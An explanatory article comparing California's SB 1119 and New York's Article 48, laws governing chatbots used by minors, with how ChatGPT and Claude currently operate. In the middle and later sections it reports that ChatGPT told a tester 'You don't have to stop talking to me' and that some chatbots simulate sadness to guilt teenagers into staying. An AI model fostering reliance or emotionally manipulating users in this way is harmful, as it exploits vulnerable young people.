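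The new laws help the 15-year-old much more than the adult in crisis, who gets the same hotline number in 2027 as in 2026. A false birth date is no longer enough for her to pass as an adult in either state, although a false age on her phone could still get her past California's check.

New York's Article 48 forbids chatbot replies that endorse or facilitate suicide, but the ban does not apply to adults whose age the company has confirmed. Article 47 requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts in these adults and refer them to help, but it does not expressly ban harmful replies. A company whose chatbot encouraged a verified adult's suicide could still face other claims, such as product liability. California requires companies to have a protocol against such replies for all users.

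Article 48 may even make it harder to help a minor in crisis. Suppose a 16-year-old tells ChatGPT on Monday that her family would manage better without her, and on Tuesday asks for help writing each of them a loving letter. OpenAI introduced safety summaries so that the model could connect such messages. But in New York, using Monday's message on Tuesday appears to count as an unsafe feature, because the message concerns her mental health and comes from an earlier session. Unlike California's memory rule, Article 48 has no exception for safety.

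The limit on emotional questions is less of a problem. If a teenager has just hinted at suicide, asking her directly whether she is thinking about it should count as a direct response. But a cautious company might train its chatbot to ask less often, even though OpenAI advises trusted contacts to ask.

### What ChatGPT for Teens would have to change

OpenAI's teen mode already bars the chatbot from romantic role-play and from claiming to have feelings, and OpenAI shows teenagers no ads. The table lists the main differences between the new laws and the mode as OpenAI described it in autumn 2026.

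| ChatGPT in autumn 2026 | California's SB 1119 | New York's Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| An account with an adult's birth date starts in the ordinary version | Use the age signal or fallback | Check the user's age first, or withhold the listed features |
| Memory is on for most teenagers with linked accounts | Off until a parent changes it, with an exception at 16 and 17 | No use of health or personal matters from earlier sessions |
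| No time limit except a parent's optional quiet hours | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | No time limit |
| A teenager without a linked parent controls the settings | Only a parent can change the required defaults | A parent cannot waive the listed restrictions |
| Chats may train OpenAI's models by default | Only uses needed for the service, safety or legal duties | No rule on training |
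| Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days | No deletion deadline | Immediate deletion after the attempt |

The deletion rule would be the easiest for OpenAI to meet. Seven days is not "immediately", but the company could instruct Persona to delete New Yorkers' documents as soon as the check ends. OpenAI would also need to review the data it receives, because Persona sends it a date of birth or an age estimate, and New York's rule appears to cover both. Receiving only confirmation that the user is an adult would be safer. The article does not address whether a company may keep that confirmation, but without it the company would have to repeat the check at every sign-in.

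The age check is a bigger change, because OpenAI currently accepts the birth date of a new user who claims to be an adult. In New York, it could start new users in a restricted version and let those who want the full version verify their age through Persona. This would be similar to what OpenAI originally promised, which was to choose the safer version when in doubt.

California's settings also conflict with how families link accounts. A teenager can unlink from a parent at any time, and OpenAI would presumably then have to restore the strict defaults. Parents of users under 16 would need a way to block access completely, whereas quiet hours block it for only part of the day. OpenAI would also have to tell linked teenagers in advance that it may alert a parent, and notify them when it sends an alert because of an imminent threat.

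It is debatable whether SB 1119 permits training on teenagers' chats. It limits the use of a minor's personal information to what is necessary for purposes such as providing or "maintaining" a service the minor requested. OpenAI might describe training as maintenance, but that would stretch the word, because ChatGPT still works for families that have turned off training on their chats.

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." From July, a reply like that could be evidence that OpenAI had not taken reasonable measures to prevent ChatGPT from encouraging reliance. In New York, ChatGPT would also have to stop giving teenagers its opinion of a song or an essay, at least in words that present the opinion as personal. Its health feature, which is on by default for eligible US teenagers, would probably also be a problem there if it uses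 medical details from an earlier session.

### What an adults-only service would have to change

Anthropic admits only adults to Claude, and under SB 1119 this spares a company most of the work. If it bars minors, it does not need time limits, parental controls, risk assessments or audits. It has two main duties, both of which probably apply to Claude if Claude is a companion chatbot:

- determine users' ages through the signal or the fallback;
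- publish a high-level description of how it does so.

Anthropic already receives age information from app stores in some states and blocks minors from signing in to the mobile app. It would have to apply that information when the same person uses Claude in a browser, and use California's fallback for people who never open the app.

New York's law requires more because it applies to chatbots with certain features, even if the company bars minors. Having users tick a box to confirm that they are 18 is not enough, because the law does not accept self-declaration. Anthropic asks for proof of age only when something suggests that a user is a minor, so it would have to check the age of every Claude user in New York or remove the twelve features from accounts it had not checked.

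An adult who refused the age check could then get a version of Claude that gives no opinions and cannot recall the previous day's conversation about a divorce. Anthropic's existing checks through Yoti would suit the other requirements well, because they include methods that don't need a government ID and Yoti deletes the images as soon as the check is done.

Companies that build on another developer's model have duties of their own. Brinsa (2026) stresses in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the obligation falls on whoever provides the chatbot to the user. So the maker of a homework app that runs on Claude can't leave compliance to Anthropic.

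### Other states, Congress and the courts

Most other state laws are closer to a middle position, protecting a minor when the company knows, or has reason to know or believe, that the user is under 18. This standard still does not protect a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and revealed little else, except in states such as Colorado and Georgia, where companies will also have to estimate users' ages starting in 2027.

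Some pending bills would give adults more protection. California's AB 1988, which was before an Assembly committee in April 2026, would require a chatbot that detects a credible expression of crisis to pause for 20 minutes and encourage the user to seek human support. The pause might keep a dangerous conversation from getting worse, but it could also leave someone alone when they most need help. New York's S7263A, which was still in the state Senate in November, would ban chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals to users of any age. Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI concerns the same conduct.

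Congress has not settled on a national standard. In October 2025, senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors, but a year later the Associated Press described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate it, according to the AP report, which Boston 25 News carried as *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in the same article, expects that other states could copy California's or New York's approach in 2027.

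Bot Mutiny had found no court decision or enforcement action under Article 48 by 30 October, two days after the signing. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has raised First Amendment concerns that could be the basis for a lawsuit.

An earlier California case suggests how such a lawsuit might go. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act covers online services that children are likely to use, and courts have blocked parts of it on free-speech and vagueness grounds. In 2026, however, the federal appeals court for California rejected the argument that the whole law unlawfully restricted the content of speech. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered this case when it examined SB 1119. It concluded that the bill's required notices would probably survive because they are factual and protect minors, and that its advertising limits are clear and narrow enough.

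The committee's free-speech analysis did not cover the rules against romance, flattery or emotional reliance. These are harder to defend because they regulate what the chatbot tells the user. California's rules are easier to defend than New York's because they require reasonable measures and define flattery by whether it is excessive for the context. New York bans flattery without defining it and also restricts what adults who have not verified their age can receive, so the state would have to justify restricting adults as well as minors.

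### Objections and the sponsors' replies

People who share the aims of New York's law worry that it is vague. The Future of Privacy Forum, as Brinsa reports, asks whether a chatbot may tell a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which could be encouragement or forbidden flattery. The forum also questions whether a single unexpected reply could break the law, because the law applies to features that produce such output "at any point" in a conversation. A language model's replies vary, so no developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never praise a student's essay too warmly.

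In another of the forum's examples, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be unable to use the earlier conversation to warn the child. Hochul defended the rule at the signing by saying that chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. But the article restricts using such information, not storing it, so a company could keep a record of the allergy but not act on it.

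Industry groups argue that the law will cut minors off from useful tools. Tech:NYC told AFP that safety should not mean minors losing tools "that help them learn and prepare for careers" (Geo News, 2026). In May, the Business Council of New York State had warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing AB 1064.

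The text does not support the prediction of a complete ban, because a chatbot can explain algebra, correct code and answer factual questions without flattering anyone or claiming to be a friend. But some companies, facing undefined terms and penalties of $25,000 per violation, may decide that a teen version for New York is not worth building, much as Chinese companies removed companions that the rules did not clearly forbid. They would still have to pay for age checks if they barred minors, which weakens the incentive to do so.

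The sponsors reply that companies chose to build products that get children attached to them. Assemblymember Alex Bores called the law the strongest in the country against "predatory AI algorithms", and Senator Kristen Gonzalez said companies had profited from giving chatbots to underage users, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users try to leave, making the users feel guilty and stay longer. Attorney General Letitia James said the law sets "clear legal parameters", in WPDH's *How New York Is Protecting Kids From Unsafe AI Features*. She can make them clearer through her regulations, for example by defining flattery and permitting the use of safety information.

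In California, the business coalition opposing SB 1119 asked legislators to wait and learn from SB 243. The coalition said SB 243 would start on 1 July 2027, but only its annual reporting duty begins then. Padilla answered that California had to fill a regulatory void to avoid repeating "the social media disaster". Assemblymember Buffy Wicks pointed to months of negotiation with stakeholders, during which legislators dropped punitive damages, replaced annual audits with audits every two years, and removed a duty to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk.

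Adults object to age checks on privacy grounds. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that they may have to pass one to get ordinary features. New York's requirements for immediate deletion and a method without a government ID reduce the danger of a leak, but they don't help adults who object to proving their age at all. California's age signal requires less of those adults, but it also catches fewer teenagers who lied about their age when they set up their phones.
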